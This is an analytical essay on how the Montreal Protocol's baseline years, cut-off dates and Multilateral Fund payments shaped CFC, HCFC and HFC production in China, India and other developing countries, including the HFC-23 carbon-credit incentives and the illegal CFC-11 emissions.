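China, the largest producer, did the opposite of what the theory predicts. Its production averaged about 45,300 tonnes in 1995 and 1996, then rose to 50,324 in 1997 and 55,402 in 1998, the first year that did not count toward its baseline. Output in 1998 was 18 per cent above the baseline of 47,004 tonnes, so China had to cut production by about 15 per cent to comply with the freeze due in July 1999. Chinese producers would have been better off making the extra tonnes earlier, when they would have raised the baseline. They may have been building up stocks before the freeze, which is a kind of early production that deadlines encourage, but growing demand could also explain the increase.

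China's halon production fell sharply after the baseline years, from 45,196 ODP tonnes in 1997 to 28,020 in 1998. But according to Zhao and Ortolano, China also began to receive money for its halon industry as a whole in 1998, in yearly instalments that depended on meeting reduction targets. These payments are probably enough to explain the fall, so it remains unclear whether companies had kept output high beforehand because they expected to be paid for cutting it.

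The most suspicious figures are those for China's CFC consumption. UNEP gives an annual average of 57,819 tonnes for 1995 to 1997. China consumed 51,076 tonnes in 1997, so it must have averaged about 61,200 in the two years before. Its factories made only about 45,300 tonnes a year in 1995 and 1996, so net imports must have averaged nearly 16,000 tonnes a year, compared with less than 1,000 in 1997. These figures are hard to reconcile with Zhao and Ortolano's statement that net imports were already falling in 1994 and 1995, although they were describing all ozone-depleting substances together.

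One possible reason is that Chinese buyers stocked up before production for rich countries' own markets ended in January 1996. Since stored CFCs count as consumption in the year of import, this would have raised the baseline, intentionally or not. As a result, China consumed 4 per cent less than its baseline in 1998 and could meet the consumption freeze without any cut.

Another possibility is that the figures were too high. Zhao and Ortolano report that before 1997 the industrial ministries collected the data for their own sectors and had an incentive to overstate consumption, because larger figures qualified them for more money from the fund. Their reports were often late and inaccurate. In the early 1990s some ministries did not know how much their own industries made or used, and the environmental agency could not check their figures. Local bureaus began to inspect factories and send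 in separate figures only in 1997, so there was little checking in two of the three baseline years.

Overstating consumption raises a country's baseline as much as actually consuming more would. If a country overstates its consumption by 5,000 tonnes in each of the three baseline years, it can consume 5,000 tonnes more than it should when the freeze begins.

Zhao and Ortolano describe poor records and an incentive for ministries to exaggerate CFC use, but they don't estimate how much any ministry added. Exaggeration also wouldn't necessarily have changed the treaty's consumption figure, which is calculated from production and trade. If the ministry in charge of refrigerators overstated what its factories used, the treaty figure would be wrong only if somebody also overstated production or imports, or left out exports. The exaggeration could more easily have affected applications for money,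 which depended on what particular industries used.

On balance, the case that CFC production was deliberately inflated is weak. Import replacement and China's own demand can account for most of the growth, and the largest producer expanded at the wrong time to benefit. The case is somewhat better for consumption, because China's imports were high in the years that counted toward its limit and then almost disappeared. But companies buying while they still could would have produced the same pattern.

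### How far to trust the numbers

The 1986 figures are the least reliable. The treaty allowed a country with no actual data to submit its "best possible estimates", and gave it three months after joining to do so. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, so they were reporting on a year five or six years in the past. India's production and consumption for 1986 are both 2,202 tonnes, which would mean that its imports and exports were either zero or exactly equal. Chile's consumption for 1986 is 28 tonnes, compared with 323 for the much smaller Uruguay, and this low starting figure makes Chile's use appear to have grown 24-fold by 1997.

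An error like this matters most where the starting figure is small. If India really made 4,000 tonnes in 1986, its output grew sixfold rather than almost elevenfold, but the total for all Article 5 countries would hardly change.

Early figures could also leave out the growth entirely. India Environment Portal's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons* describes treaty data for 1986 to 1990 showing that Brazil, Venezuela, the Philippines and several other developing countries had reduced their use of CFCs. The data did not include China or India, which had only just joined the treaty and had not yet reported.

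Later reports still had gaps. By September 1998, 28 of the 163 countries required to report data for 1996 had not sent any, and China, India and Brazil were among the many that had not completed their figures for the baseline years. The UNEP totals for 1997 leave out six countries that had no figure for 1986. Together, these countries consumed about 5,800 tonnes, mainly in Nigeria. Exporters also reported selling about 7,600 tonnes more new CFC in 1997 than importers reported buying. Some of this extra CFC may have gone to countries that filed no report.

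Some corrections were large. In 1998 UNEP listed Singapore's consumption for the previous year as 4,268 tonnes. In its next report, UNEP revised that figure to minus 179, meaning that Singapore, which made no CFCs, had exported more than it imported. Singapore's traders bought CFCs and sold them abroad, so if an export form was missing, CFCs that had left the country could be counted as national consumption.

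The main difficulty, which better records would not solve, is that every developing country that qualified got the same ten extra years, so there is no similar country without a grace period to compare them with. Industrialised countries had much earlier deadlines, but they were also richer, already had refrigerators, and were home to the companies developing the substitutes. We therefore cannot tell from these figures how much CFC China would have made in 1997 if its limits had started in 1989.

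Comparing developing countries helps a little to explain the growth. Argentina and Brazil had the same grace period, baseline years and access to the fund as China and India, yet their production fell below its 1986 level, so a long delay was not enough to produce growth. The countries that expanded most had fast-growing industries at home, as China did, or customers abroad who needed a new supplier, as India did, and the delay allowed them to meet that demand.

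## 1995 to 2010: what was paid to close the CFC plants

In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants. Together, these sums equalled almost a quarter of all the money the fund had received since contributions began in 1991. Most of the production it was paying to end had been added since 1986. At the same price per tonne, ending only the amount the two countries produced in 1986 would have cost about $42 million instead of $232 million.

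### Why the fund began to pay producers

In its first years the fund mainly paid companies that used CFCs. In the year to November 1995, the Executive Committee approved 289 investment projects costing $202 million, all in industries such as refrigeration, foam and aerosols, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995). The projects were slow to take effect. By that November, all the work paid for by the fund had eliminated 7,500 ODP tonnes, while CFC production in developing countries had more than doubled since 1986.

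Paying users one at a time also did little to control the national total. If a refrigerator factory stopped buying CFCs, its supplier could sell to a foam company instead. The World Bank, which ran the fund's largest projects in China, had financed conversions there company by company. The World Bank (2014) later called this method slow and costly, and said it gave no control over national production and consumption.

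The halon industry was the first in China that the fund tried paying for as a whole. In November 1997 the committee approved $62 million in principle for China's halon producers and users together. It released the money in yearly instalments, on condition that China kept to an agreed schedule of cuts (UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Tenth Meeting of the Parties* (1998)). The CFC agreements of 1999 followed much the same pattern.

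### Which costs counted

For a refrigerator maker, the extra cost of complying with the treaty is largely the price of new machines. When a CFC plant closes, its owner mostly loses future income.

In 1992, governments agreed on a list of costs that the fund may pay. The list, reprinted in the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*, includes "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of plants that made the banned chemicals. For example, if a plant could have run until 2015 but has to stop in 2010, the owner loses five years of earnings. The list didn't explain how to value those lost earnings. An owner could argue that the plant would have run for decades at full capacity, and a donor could answer that the treaty would have closed it by 2010 anyway.

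The committee settled the smaller items first. In May 1996 it agreed that the scrap value of an old plant should generally cover the cost of dismantling it, and that the fund would not pay to clean up the site, although owners still had to clean it up responsibly. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (1996) lists no separate payment for workers who lost their jobs. The committee had not decided on enforced idleness, potentially the largest item, and that October it asked India to present on it to an expert group.

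Two years later the committee's subgroup on production was still discussing how to assess compensation. In November 1998, to speed things up, the committee told the subgroup to start considering closure proposals as well. The two agreements that followed were for lump sums, which look more like the result of bargaining than of a formula for lost profit.

### How auditors checked the plants

The owner of a CFC plant knows more about its capacity, costs and condition than a donor government does, and has an incentive to overstate its value. The committee therefore wanted an independent check before it discussed money. Under the 1996 rules, each producing country had to fill in a form with basic data about its plants by the end of that year. It also had to give eight months' notice before submitting a closure plan, so that the committee could commission a technical audit by a team of local and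 foreign experts. The committee would then use the results as a reference point for judging the plan.

In March 1998 the committee set aside $600,000 for the audits, and the fund's secretariat arranged them for the plants in China and India. The committee relaxed the order of events slightly in July 1998, when it said that China could informally circulate an "innovative" proposal before the audited figures were final. It kept the audit consultant on into 1999 to help the subgroup during the negotiations.

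Auditors can determine a plant's capacity and condition, but not how much its owner would have earned in 2006 or whether the owner built it partly in the hope of being paid to close it.

### The 1995 cut-off date

A cut-off date for compensation removes the incentive to build a plant in order to be paid for closing it, because capacity installed after that date doesn't qualify. The fund's Executive Committee adopted such a date in 1995, when it decided not to consider any project to convert capacity installed after late July of that year. UNEP's 1995 report gives the date as 28 July, the last day of the committee's seventeenth meeting, but later fund documents generally use 25 July, the day before the meeting opened.

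The three days make no practical difference, since nobody can build a factory in that time. The committee applied the rule almost as soon as it announced it, so companies had no grace period for installing new equipment before the date. By contrast, they had known the baseline years for consumption since 1987.

The committee justified the rule by citing "technological advances". Presumably it reasoned that a company buying equipment in 1995 could already choose a kind that didn't need CFCs, and should not expect donors to pay for a bad choice.

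The rule came very late as protection against overbuilding of CFC plants. Developing countries were already producing about as much in 1995 as they would in the next two years, so most of the plants the fund later paid to close must have been running by then. A cut-off in 1990 would have excluded much more, probably including over half of India's 1997 output. But China and India were still holding out for money in 1990, and a rule that denied them compensation for their newest plants would have made membership less attractive to the countries other governments most wanted to join.

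It is also unclear how far the 1995 decision covered CFC producers, because its wording concerns the conversion of capacity and the committee had not yet written any rules for producers. The decision also did not affect the baseline. A plant that started up in September 1995 might not have qualified for money, but every tonne it made until the end of 1997 still raised its country's later production limit.

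### China's agreement

The subgroup that negotiated both agreements consisted of Brazil, Canada, China, India, Italy and the United States. China and India therefore helped draft the terms for closing their own plants, although the donors as a group could block any agreement.

The committee approved the Chinese agreement in March 1999. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999), China would receive $150 million over ten years for the "phased reduction and closure" of its entire CFC production capacity. The news service edie reported at the time that the plan also included training for all of China's local environmental bodies. This addressed a weakness, since the national agency had largely kept those bodies out of the work until 1997.

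The agreement came just in time for the July 1999 freeze, which required China to cut production by about 15 per cent. At the end of that year, China told other governments that it had met the freeze with support from the fund and other donors (UNEP's *Report of the 11th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*).

### How India got $82 million

India's negotiations took about four years. Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000) reports that India asked for $250 million and that the World Bank estimated the cost of the phase-out at $179 million. Donors refused to go above $59 million even after India came down to $101 million. The final figure was $82 million, about halfway between those two positions.

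The magazine places this last round at the Beijing meeting in November 1999. But UNEP describes the text the committee approved there as a consensus agreement of 1 October, so the two sides had probably negotiated most of it before the meeting.

The final sum was less than half of the World Bank's estimate. Either the estimate was much too high, or the price depended more on what donors would pay than on what the closures would cost. There is some support for the second explanation, since India gave up $149 million of its claim during the talks, and its plants can hardly have lost that much value in four years.

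India was to receive $12 million at once, $22 million over the next two years and then $6 million a year from 2002 to 2009. It would have about two-fifths of the money by the end of 2001, although the treaty's first deep cut was not due until 2005. But if India had stopped closing plants at the end of 2001, the fund could have withheld the remaining $48 million.

For this money India agreed to close all of its CFC capacity and, "eventually", its capacity to make HCFCs, related chemicals that do less harm to the ozone layer. China's agreement covered only CFCs.

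### The price of a tonne

Dividing each payment by the country's 1997 production gives about $2,980 per ODP tonne for China and $3,470 for India. Down To Earth quotes unnamed analysts who considered India's grant a gain because of this higher rate. At China's rate, India would have received about $70 million. But the comparison depends very much on the year chosen, because India's output fell in 1998 while China's rose.

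| Payment per ODP tonne of annual production | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 production | $2,980 | $3,470 |
| 1998 production | $2,710 | $4,100 |
| Average for 1995–97 | $3,190 | about $3,600 |

These figures are the cost of ending one tonne of *annual* production, not the cost of keeping one tonne of CFCs out of the air. For each tonne in its baseline, a country could still legally have made about seven tonnes between the freeze in July 1999 and the final deadline in 2010. If both countries had closed every plant on the day of the freeze, donors would have paid about $460 for each tonne that China gave up and $520 for each tonne that India gave up. Both countries kept producing for years, as the agreements allowed, so the cost of each tonne not made was higher.

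The ratio also leaves out the cost to CFC users, which is partly why closing the plants appears cheap. When a country closes its CFC plants, its refrigerator and foam factories still have to change their equipment. In the fund's 1995 approvals, foam projects cost on average about $4,700 per ODP tonne and refrigeration projects about $16,400. The World Bank's main project in China, which covered producers and users of several chemicals, received $440 million in grants, and the CFC production agreement accounted for only about a third of that.

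India's figure needs two further corrections, and both reduce it. Some of the $82 million was for HCFC capacity, although the agreement does not price that separately. Money paid in 2009 was also worth less than money paid in 1999. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the ten years of payments were worth about $68 million at the start, or some $2,860 per tonne of 1997 production.

### Quotas, bids and the end of production

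In China, the government had to divide the closures among several dozen CFC and halon factories. According to the World Bank, this was done through a yearly auction throughout the project. Companies stated how much of the chemicals they would eliminate and the payment they wanted, and those that asked for the least per kilogram got contracts.

Unlike an audit, an auction of this kind gives owners a reason to reveal the lowest payment they would accept. It did not reduce what donors paid, because they had already promised China a fixed total. Any savings stayed in China, where the government could spend them on other parts of the phase-out.

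The World Bank paid according to results, and inspectors certified that companies had dismantled their old equipment. Since 1998 the fund had also required each company to agree, before its project began, to a list of equipment it would destroy or make unusable. Otherwise an owner could have taken the money and sold the reactor to a neighbour, leaving national capacity unchanged.

China closed its last six CFC production facilities on 1 July 2007, two and a half years before the deadline. It had already shut 31 factories that made CFCs or halons, according to a copy of the announcement published by the Global Policy Forum. The only CFC production left was for inhalers for asthma and other lung diseases, according to another copy published by the Brazilian environmental group Pick-upau. By 2013 the inhaler makers were drawing on a stockpile, which officials expected to last until regulators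 approved new formulas (World Bank's *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ*).

Stopping production early, in mid-2007, probably achieved less than the cuts China made before then, when its yearly limits under the agreement could be lower than the treaty required. By 2007 the treaty would have limited China to 15 per cent of its baseline, or about 7,050 tonnes a year. Stopping that year therefore meant giving up at most 17,600 tonnes of legal production, roughly a third of China's 1997 output. The World Bank also lists the accelerated phase-out of CFCs and halons as a separate part of the project, so money beyond the $150 million may have paid for it.

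India also had annual quotas, with verification and independent audits (World Bank's *India* (2001)). These controls seem to have worked. Down To Earth's *A case of myopia?*, written before 2003, put India's production in the previous year at 18,000 tonnes, although the treaty allowed more than 22,000 until the end of 2004. A shrinking market could explain some of the difference. The Executive Committee later set up a group to discuss speeding up India's closure (UNEP), and India stopped making CFCs in August 2008, except for some essential uses.

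### Did Indian companies get a windfall?

*A case of myopia?* calls the treaty a windfall for India's four CFC producers, which were to receive $80 million of the $82 million as compensation. The magazine's sources said the companies had begun to consider simply making more HCFCs, which they already produced and which the rules of the time let developing countries make until 2040. The industry would not tell the public how it was spending the money. In January 2000 the same magazine had reported that the companies were expected to spend it on developing alternatives to CFCs.

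This complaint is weaker where it concerns the move to HCFCs. The agreement paid for closing CFC plants, and an owner who has been compensated for a lost business is normally free to start another. HCFC-22, the main HCFC that these companies made, destroys about a twentieth as much ozone per tonne as CFC-11. Cleaner options were also hard to get. One Indian company that wanted to make the refrigerant HFC-134a said a multinational had quoted $25 million for the technology, when estimates put its cost at no more than $8 million. Two of the four producers, SRF and Navin Fluorine, were helping to fund research in Hyderabad into their own process.

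A rough calculation suggests that the companies received more than they lost. Talbot gives a 1987 price of about $1,100 a tonne for CFC-11, and the fund paid India about $520 for each tonne that its plants could still legally have made. Unless nearly half the selling price was profit, this was more than the companies would have lost by closing at once, and they were allowed to keep producing for years. India reduced the loss further by banning the manufacture of products that used CFCs from January 2003, which left the producers more reliant on exports.

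This calculation uses an old price, and CFCs may have become more expensive as plants in industrialised countries closed. The payments also had to cover any redundancy and clean-up costs. Still, the profit margin would have to be very high for lost profit alone to equal the compensation.

The World Bank, which managed China's phase-out and so is hardly a neutral judge, calls it "timely and cost-effective". There is a good argument for this view, and it applies to India as well. Donors were paying for a government's agreement, which was worth more than the companies' lost profit. Since the treaty made compliance depend on financial help, India could have announced that it was unable to comply without more money, and other governments would have had little ground for complaint. Given that risk, about $8 million a year, a third of what India had first asked for, was a modest price for ending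 the second-largest remaining CFC industry outside the rich countries.

Both sides can be right, because the damage from continued production falls on everyone while the profit goes to a few companies. A payment can therefore be cheap for the donors and still exceed what the owners lost. The problem is that the payment grew with the industry. At $3,470 a tonne, India's production in 1986 would have earned it less than $8 million. Given the timing of the growth, the evidence that anyone expanded to collect a larger payment is weak, but a country that had kept its CFC industry small would have been paid much less.

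### CFC-11 emissions after 2012

Atmospheric measurements provide a check on paid closures that doesn't depend on factory records. CFC-11 breaks down slowly and at a fairly well-known rate, so scientists can estimate emissions from how quickly its concentration falls. Some emissions were bound to continue after production ended, because old foam and cooling equipment leak for decades, but they should have declined.

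Stephen Montzka and colleagues found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that CFC-11 emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than before, an increase of about a quarter. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in air circulation could explain part of the apparent rise, but the researchers concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

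*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Matthew Rigby and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China. Stations in South Korea and Japan record a jump in concentration when the wind brings polluted air from the mainland, and the paper combined these measurements with wind models to estimate where the gas came from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. This rise was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The source of the rest is harder to locate because the monitoring stations cover only part of the world.

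The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in 2018 that 18 Chinese companies admitted making foam with CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Most of the CFC in insulating foam stays there for many years, so illegal production may have been several times as large as the extra emissions.

The World Bank had not expected this. In its completion report of December 2013, it rated the risk to the project's results as "negligible", at about the time emissions were starting to rise. That judgement may have been fair for the plants the fund had paid to close. Air measurements cannot identify a factory, and neither study showed that any compensated owner had gone back to making CFCs. But small foam manufacturers still wanted a cheap chemical, and closing the old plants had not made CFC-11 harder to produce.

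Governments adopted a decision on CFC-11 emissions at UNEP's *Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* in 2018, and a task force of the treaty's technical panel reported on the emissions the following year (TEAP, 2019). Zhao Yingmin, a Chinese vice-minister, promised inspections to stop the illegal production and use of CFC-11 (Hou, 2019, *China phases out 280,000 metric tons of ozone-depleting substances*).

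Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and those from eastern China returned to roughly their level before 2013, according to two studies published in 2021, one led by Montzka and the other by Sunyoung Park. The timing suggests that inspections and publicity caused the drop. The fund could not have paid the new producers to close, because its 1995 cut-off date excluded them. For the same reason, they probably did not build their plants in the hope of such a payment.

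## 2000 to 2026: the same problem with HCFCs and HFCs

Many factories that gave up CFCs switched to HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less, and later to HFCs, which contain no chlorine and don't damage it but do warm the climate. Governments limited HCFCs first and then HFCs. Both times, they gave developing countries a grace period, money and a baseline calculated from years that had not yet begun. They became stricter about which factories qualified for compensation, but companies could still influence each baseline.

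| | CFCs | HCFCs | HFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline years | 1995–97 | 2009–10 | 2020–22 or 2024–26 |
| When governments set them | 1987 (consumption), 1997 (production) | September 2007 | October 2016 |
| Cut-off date | July 1995 | 21 September 2007 | 1 January 2020 or 2024 |
| Later allowance for each extra tonne in the baseline years | 2.3 tonnes | 5.8 tonnes | 5.5 tonnes by 2044, then more |

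The last row is calculated from each timetable, using the 2020–22 baseline for HFCs. A country that raised its HCFC output by one tonne in both 2009 and 2010 could make about 11.6 extra tonnes over the following decades. For HFCs the allowance never runs out, because the final limit for these countries is a fifth of the baseline rather than zero. Extra output in a baseline year therefore allowed more later production under the HCFC and HFC timetables than under the CFC one.

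### The 2007 decision on HCFCs

Under the rules in place before 2007, developing countries did not have to limit HCFC production until 2016, when they were to freeze it at the 2015 level, according to the industry group EFCTC. They were to stop using HCFCs in 2040. Each extra tonne produced in 2015 would therefore have allowed one more tonne a year from 2016 through 2039, or 24 tonnes in total.

Governments replaced this timetable in Montreal in September 2007. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) records that the United States suggested 2008 and 2009 as the baseline, while many developing countries wanted 2009 and 2010 or later. Governments settled on 2009–10 in exchange for larger cuts. Developing countries would freeze production and consumption in 2013, cut them by 10 per cent by 2015, 35 per cent by 2020 and 67.5 per cent by 2025, and stop in 2030,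 apart from a small amount for servicing old equipment.

Companies thus had fifteen months' notice before the baseline years began. They could not have raised a baseline set in past years by producing more. But delegates disagreed about the accuracy of HCFC figures from before 2007, which probably made a past baseline harder to agree on, and the final decision ordered surveys to improve the data. Countries whose industries were growing quickly also had an obvious reason to oppose a past baseline.

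China made an average of 434,297 tonnes of HCFCs a year in 2009 and 2010, according to the World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018). That was almost eight times the weight of the CFCs it made in 1998, but only about half as damaging to the ozone layer. China accounted for 88 per cent of the combined baseline of 32,989 ODP tonnes for the seven developing countries that produced HCFCs.

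Much of this was ordinary demand. Kuwait's delegate in Montreal pointed to the growth of Asian cities and their rising use of HCFCs, and other developing countries bought nearly half of China's output. The treaty had also created some of the demand, because the Multilateral Fund had paid companies to replace CFCs with HCFCs.

### A cut-off date that moved by twelve years

The fund's Executive Committee set the HCFC cut-off at 21 September 2007, the last day of the Montreal meeting. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010), the committee would not consider any project to convert HCFC-based manufacturing capacity installed after that date. The rule covered factories that use HCFCs, such as those making foam and air conditioners. In July 2010 the committee still had not agreed on rules for the plants that produce HCFCs.

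The committee adopted the date only in April 2010. A company that installed an HCFC line in 2008 could have hoped to be paid for converting it, then learned two years later that it would not be. A backdated rule like this works well to deter companies from building lines for the compensation, provided they expect governments to enforce it.

They had some reason for doubt. The committee already had a cut-off date, July 1995, and the 2007 decision required it to change the rules for factories built since then. The new date made twelve more years of construction eligible for funding. An earlier decision had also excluded companies from further payments if they had already used the fund's money to switch from CFCs to HCFCs. In 2010 the committee reversed this and agreed to pay the full extra cost of a second conversion if a country needed it to meet its targets, or if it was among the cheapest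 ways to do so.

There were good reasons to be generous, because the treaty had encouraged companies to use HCFCs and an early ban required the consent of their governments. But an owner who had seen the 1995 date relaxed could reasonably expect a later date to be relaxed too.

### HFC-23: paying plants to destroy their waste

Carbon credits gave some HCFC producers a separate reason to keep their output high. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, buyers in industrialised countries paid for emission cuts in developing ones. Each credit stood for a cut of one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, below a baseline of the emissions that would otherwise have occurred. Scientific American's *Making Carbon Markets Work (extended version)* gives the example of a wind farm in China that earns credits for avoiding the emissions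 of the coal it replaces.

A plant making HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, also produces a little HFC-23 as waste. HFC-23 has about 12,000 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, according to Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), so destroying one tonne earned about 12,000 credits.

Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and 3 kilograms of HFC-23 for every 100 kilograms of product. Burning the resulting 300 tonnes of HFC-23 earns 3.6 million credits, worth $36 million at $10 each. TEAP's *Decision XXXVII/6 Replenishment Task Force Report* (2026) gives estimates of up to $4.37 a kilogram for the running cost of burning the gas, or $1.3 million a year for this plant. The credits bring in about $3,600 for each tonne of HCFC-22, so the owner can profit from making another tonne even if the HCFC-22 itself sells at a loss.

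Michael Wara of Stanford University estimated in a 2007 commentary in *Nature* that the credits would cost buyers about €4.7 billion by 2012, while paying the plants directly to capture and destroy the gas would cost less than €100 million. He told Marketplace that the money was going to one industry and that this was probably not the best way to spend it. A textbook from Macmillan reports his calculation that in some years companies earned more than twice as much from the credits as from the coolant.

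Overpaying wastes money but does not by itself add to emissions. Emissions rise if plants make more of the gas in order to destroy it, because the buyers of the credits can then emit more carbon dioxide without a real cut to offset it.

The mechanism's regulators had foreseen this. Only plants with at least three years of operation between 2000 and 2004 could earn credits, and only on HCFC-22 output up to their highest level in that period. The regulators also capped credited HFC-23 at 3 per cent of HCFC-22 production. New plants could not earn credits, because the qualifying years were over. But a plant below its ceilings could still earn more credits by making more HCFC-22 or by running the process to give off more HFC-23.

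In 2011, Lambert Schneider tested the safeguards using the projects' mandatory monitoring reports. He found that some plants generated more HFC-23 when they could claim credits for it than when they could not. This is much better evidence than the national totals available for CFCs, because it compares the same plant under two sets of incentives. It shows manipulation at some plants, but not how much HCFC-22 the whole industry made to earn credits.

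The credits may also have raised the HCFC baseline, since plants were still earning them in 2009 and 2010. Any HCFC-22 that plants made to earn credits and sold as a coolant counted towards their country's later allowance. TEAP had warned governments of the credits' effect on HCFC-22 production at the 2007 meeting where they chose the baseline years. The effect was limited because output above a plant's 2000–04 peak earned no credits. The credits could keep production up at existing plants, but they did not directly reward the later expansion.

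When the credits ended, the opposite problem appeared, because owners no longer had a reason to run their incinerators. According to the World Bank, HFC-23 emissions in China fell from 62.5 per cent in 2013 to 2.2 per cent in 2016 under a government support programme. These percentages apparently refer to the share of the gas that plants released. They need some caution, because in late 2024 the fund's subgroup on production was still considering a discrepancy between China's official HFC-23 emissions and the figures in its verification reports.

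The Multilateral Fund now pays much less per kilogram for destroying HFC-23 than carbon credits did. Its agreements with Argentina and Mexico provide $1.40 and $3.28 for each kilogram destroyed, after verification, in addition to investment costs. At $10 a credit, carbon credits were worth about $120 a kilogram. The Fund's payments are close to the cost of burning the gas, so they give producers little reason to make more of it.

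### The 2013 agreement with China

In April 2013 the fund offered China up to $385 million to end HCFC production by 2030. (UNEP's press release gave $380 million, but TEAP, citing the agreement, gives the higher figure.) China produced 92 per cent of developing countries' HCFCs, according to UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013). It agreed to retire idle surplus capacity as well as operating plants.

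Closing an idle production line does not reduce this year's output, but the closures should include idle lines because someone could restart them. If donors pay one factory to close and its neighbour has a spare line, the neighbour can take over the closed factory's customers. National quotas should prevent that, but an idle line makes cheating easier and remains available for uses that the treaty does not limit. For the same reason, China promised that plants receiving money would not switch to making HCFCs as raw material for other chemicals, such as Teflon.

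An idle plant earns nothing, so its owner loses little by giving it up. Compensating the owner rewards building too much, and the next industry facing a limit can see this. The 2007 cut-off date would have offered some protection, but the committee had adopted it for factories that use HCFCs, and UNEP's announcement mentions no date for plants that produce them.

Donors may not have paid much extra for the idle lines. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* describes the money as covering them, while UNEP presents their retirement as part of what China agreed to do in the deal. The full $385 million works out to about $890 per tonne of baseline production, little more than a quarter of the roughly $3,190 per tonne paid under China's CFC agreement. Relative to the ozone damage avoided, however, the HCFC price was about four times the CFC price,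 because a tonne of HCFCs does much less damage.

Results from the first stage suggest that the surplus was large. For $95 million, China cut annual production by 58,864 tonnes and closed almost 110,000 tonnes of annual capacity, according to the World Bank. Nearly half of the closed capacity was therefore not matched by a fall in national output. The Bank signed nine closure contracts and paid twelve companies to accept lower quotas, at a fixed rate per kilogram instead of the auction prices China had used for CFCs.

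Donors bargained harder in later stages. In 2018 the Bank applied for $210 million for producers in the second stage. By 2026 the committee had approved $67 million beyond the original $95 million, and the fund's plans included about $47 million for the last stage. If nothing is added, China will receive a little over half of the ceiling announced in 2013.

Production has fallen faster than the treaty required. China made about 11,400 ODP tonnes in 2024, 39 per cent of its baseline, when the treaty allowed 65 per cent. India, which has no HCFC agreement comparable to China's, made 1,362 ODP tonnes of HCFC-22, or 57 per cent of its baseline. India had already promised in its 1999 CFC settlement to close its HCFC capacity, which may be why donors have been reluctant to pay again. It asked for an audit of its plants, normally a step towards compensation, but years later the committee had still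 not approved one.

*EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, raises concern that developing countries produced more HCFCs than they consumed in every year from 2014 to 2024. The excess totalled 19,976 ODP tonnes, enough to supply them for 1.7 years at the 2025 limit. This gap could come from exports to industrialised countries or from shipments that importing countries fail to report. It cannot come from stockpiling in the producing countries, because the treaty counts HCFCs stored in the country that made them as consumption.

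### HFC output during the baseline years

The 2016 Kigali Amendment brought HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. China and most other developing countries measure their cuts from 2020–22 levels, and India and some others from 2024–26 levels. Each country's HFC baseline also includes 65 per cent of its old HCFC baseline, to allow for factories still moving from HCFCs to HFCs. As a result, anything that raised HCFC output in 2009 and 2010, including carbon credits, also raised the HFC allowance a decade later. The HCFC component makes up about 24 per cent of China's HFC production baseline.

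TEAP's figures for HFC production, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, cover China's baseline years and the start of India's:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,212 | 1,427 | 1,581 | 1,472 | 1,530 | 1,853 |
| India | – | 41 | 58 | 63 | 68 | 100 (estimate) |

China's output rose by 30 per cent between the first and last baseline years, then fell by 7 per cent the year after. We would expect this pattern if producers were trying to raise their baseline. China's CFC figures fit that explanation less well, because production kept rising after the baseline years. Individual companies may also have expanded to gain a larger share of the national quota, if they expected the government to divide it according to past output.

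The main difficulty with this reading is the pandemic, which disrupted industry and trade in 2020, so some of the later rise was probably recovery. Production grew again in 2024 but stayed below the 2022 peak. The pattern is suspicious, but three years of national totals are not enough to distinguish a recovery from a race for quotas.

India's figures, by contrast, suggest that producers were not trying to raise the country's baseline. In 2024, the first of its three baseline years, production rose by 32 per cent in weight but by only 9 per cent in warming effect, so the growth was mainly in weaker HFCs. Because the baseline is measured in warming effect, a producer trying to raise it would have favoured the most powerful gases. However, the data do not yet cover 2025 or 2026, and 2026 is not over.

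The Environmental Investigation Agency examined consumption data from eleven smaller countries that applied for funding in late 2025 and had 2020–22 baselines. Five of them, including Ethiopia, Tanzania and Serbia, used less in 2024 than their baseline average, while Botswana used two and a half times as much. The agency reports unusually large increases during the baseline years in several countries, but it blames uncertain data and does not accuse any country of inflating its figures. Somalia asked to revise its 2022 consumption, which would raise its baseline by 16 per cent. Since the baseline averages three years, the correction to 2022 must be about 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, close to the country's normal annual consumption. Somalia agreed to keep its existing 2029 target even if the reviewing committee accepts the change.

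The formula has probably added more to allowances than any manipulation of the data. In 2020–22, developing countries' HCFC consumption averaged only 41 per cent of its baseline, so adding 65 per cent of that baseline to their HFC allowances gave them room for a move away from HCFCs that had already partly happened. Of 73 national plans the fund had approved, 61 allow a country to use more HFCs in 2029 than it did on average in the baseline years. China could produce 9 per cent more than it did in 2024 and still meet the limit for 2029. (TEAP's text puts China's 2024 production at 70 per cent of the baseline, but its own table gives 83 per cent.) Because a generous baseline delays cuts, it also delays the payments donors make for them, and TEAP expects China and India to need only $2 million for HFC producers in 2027–29, to prepare plans.

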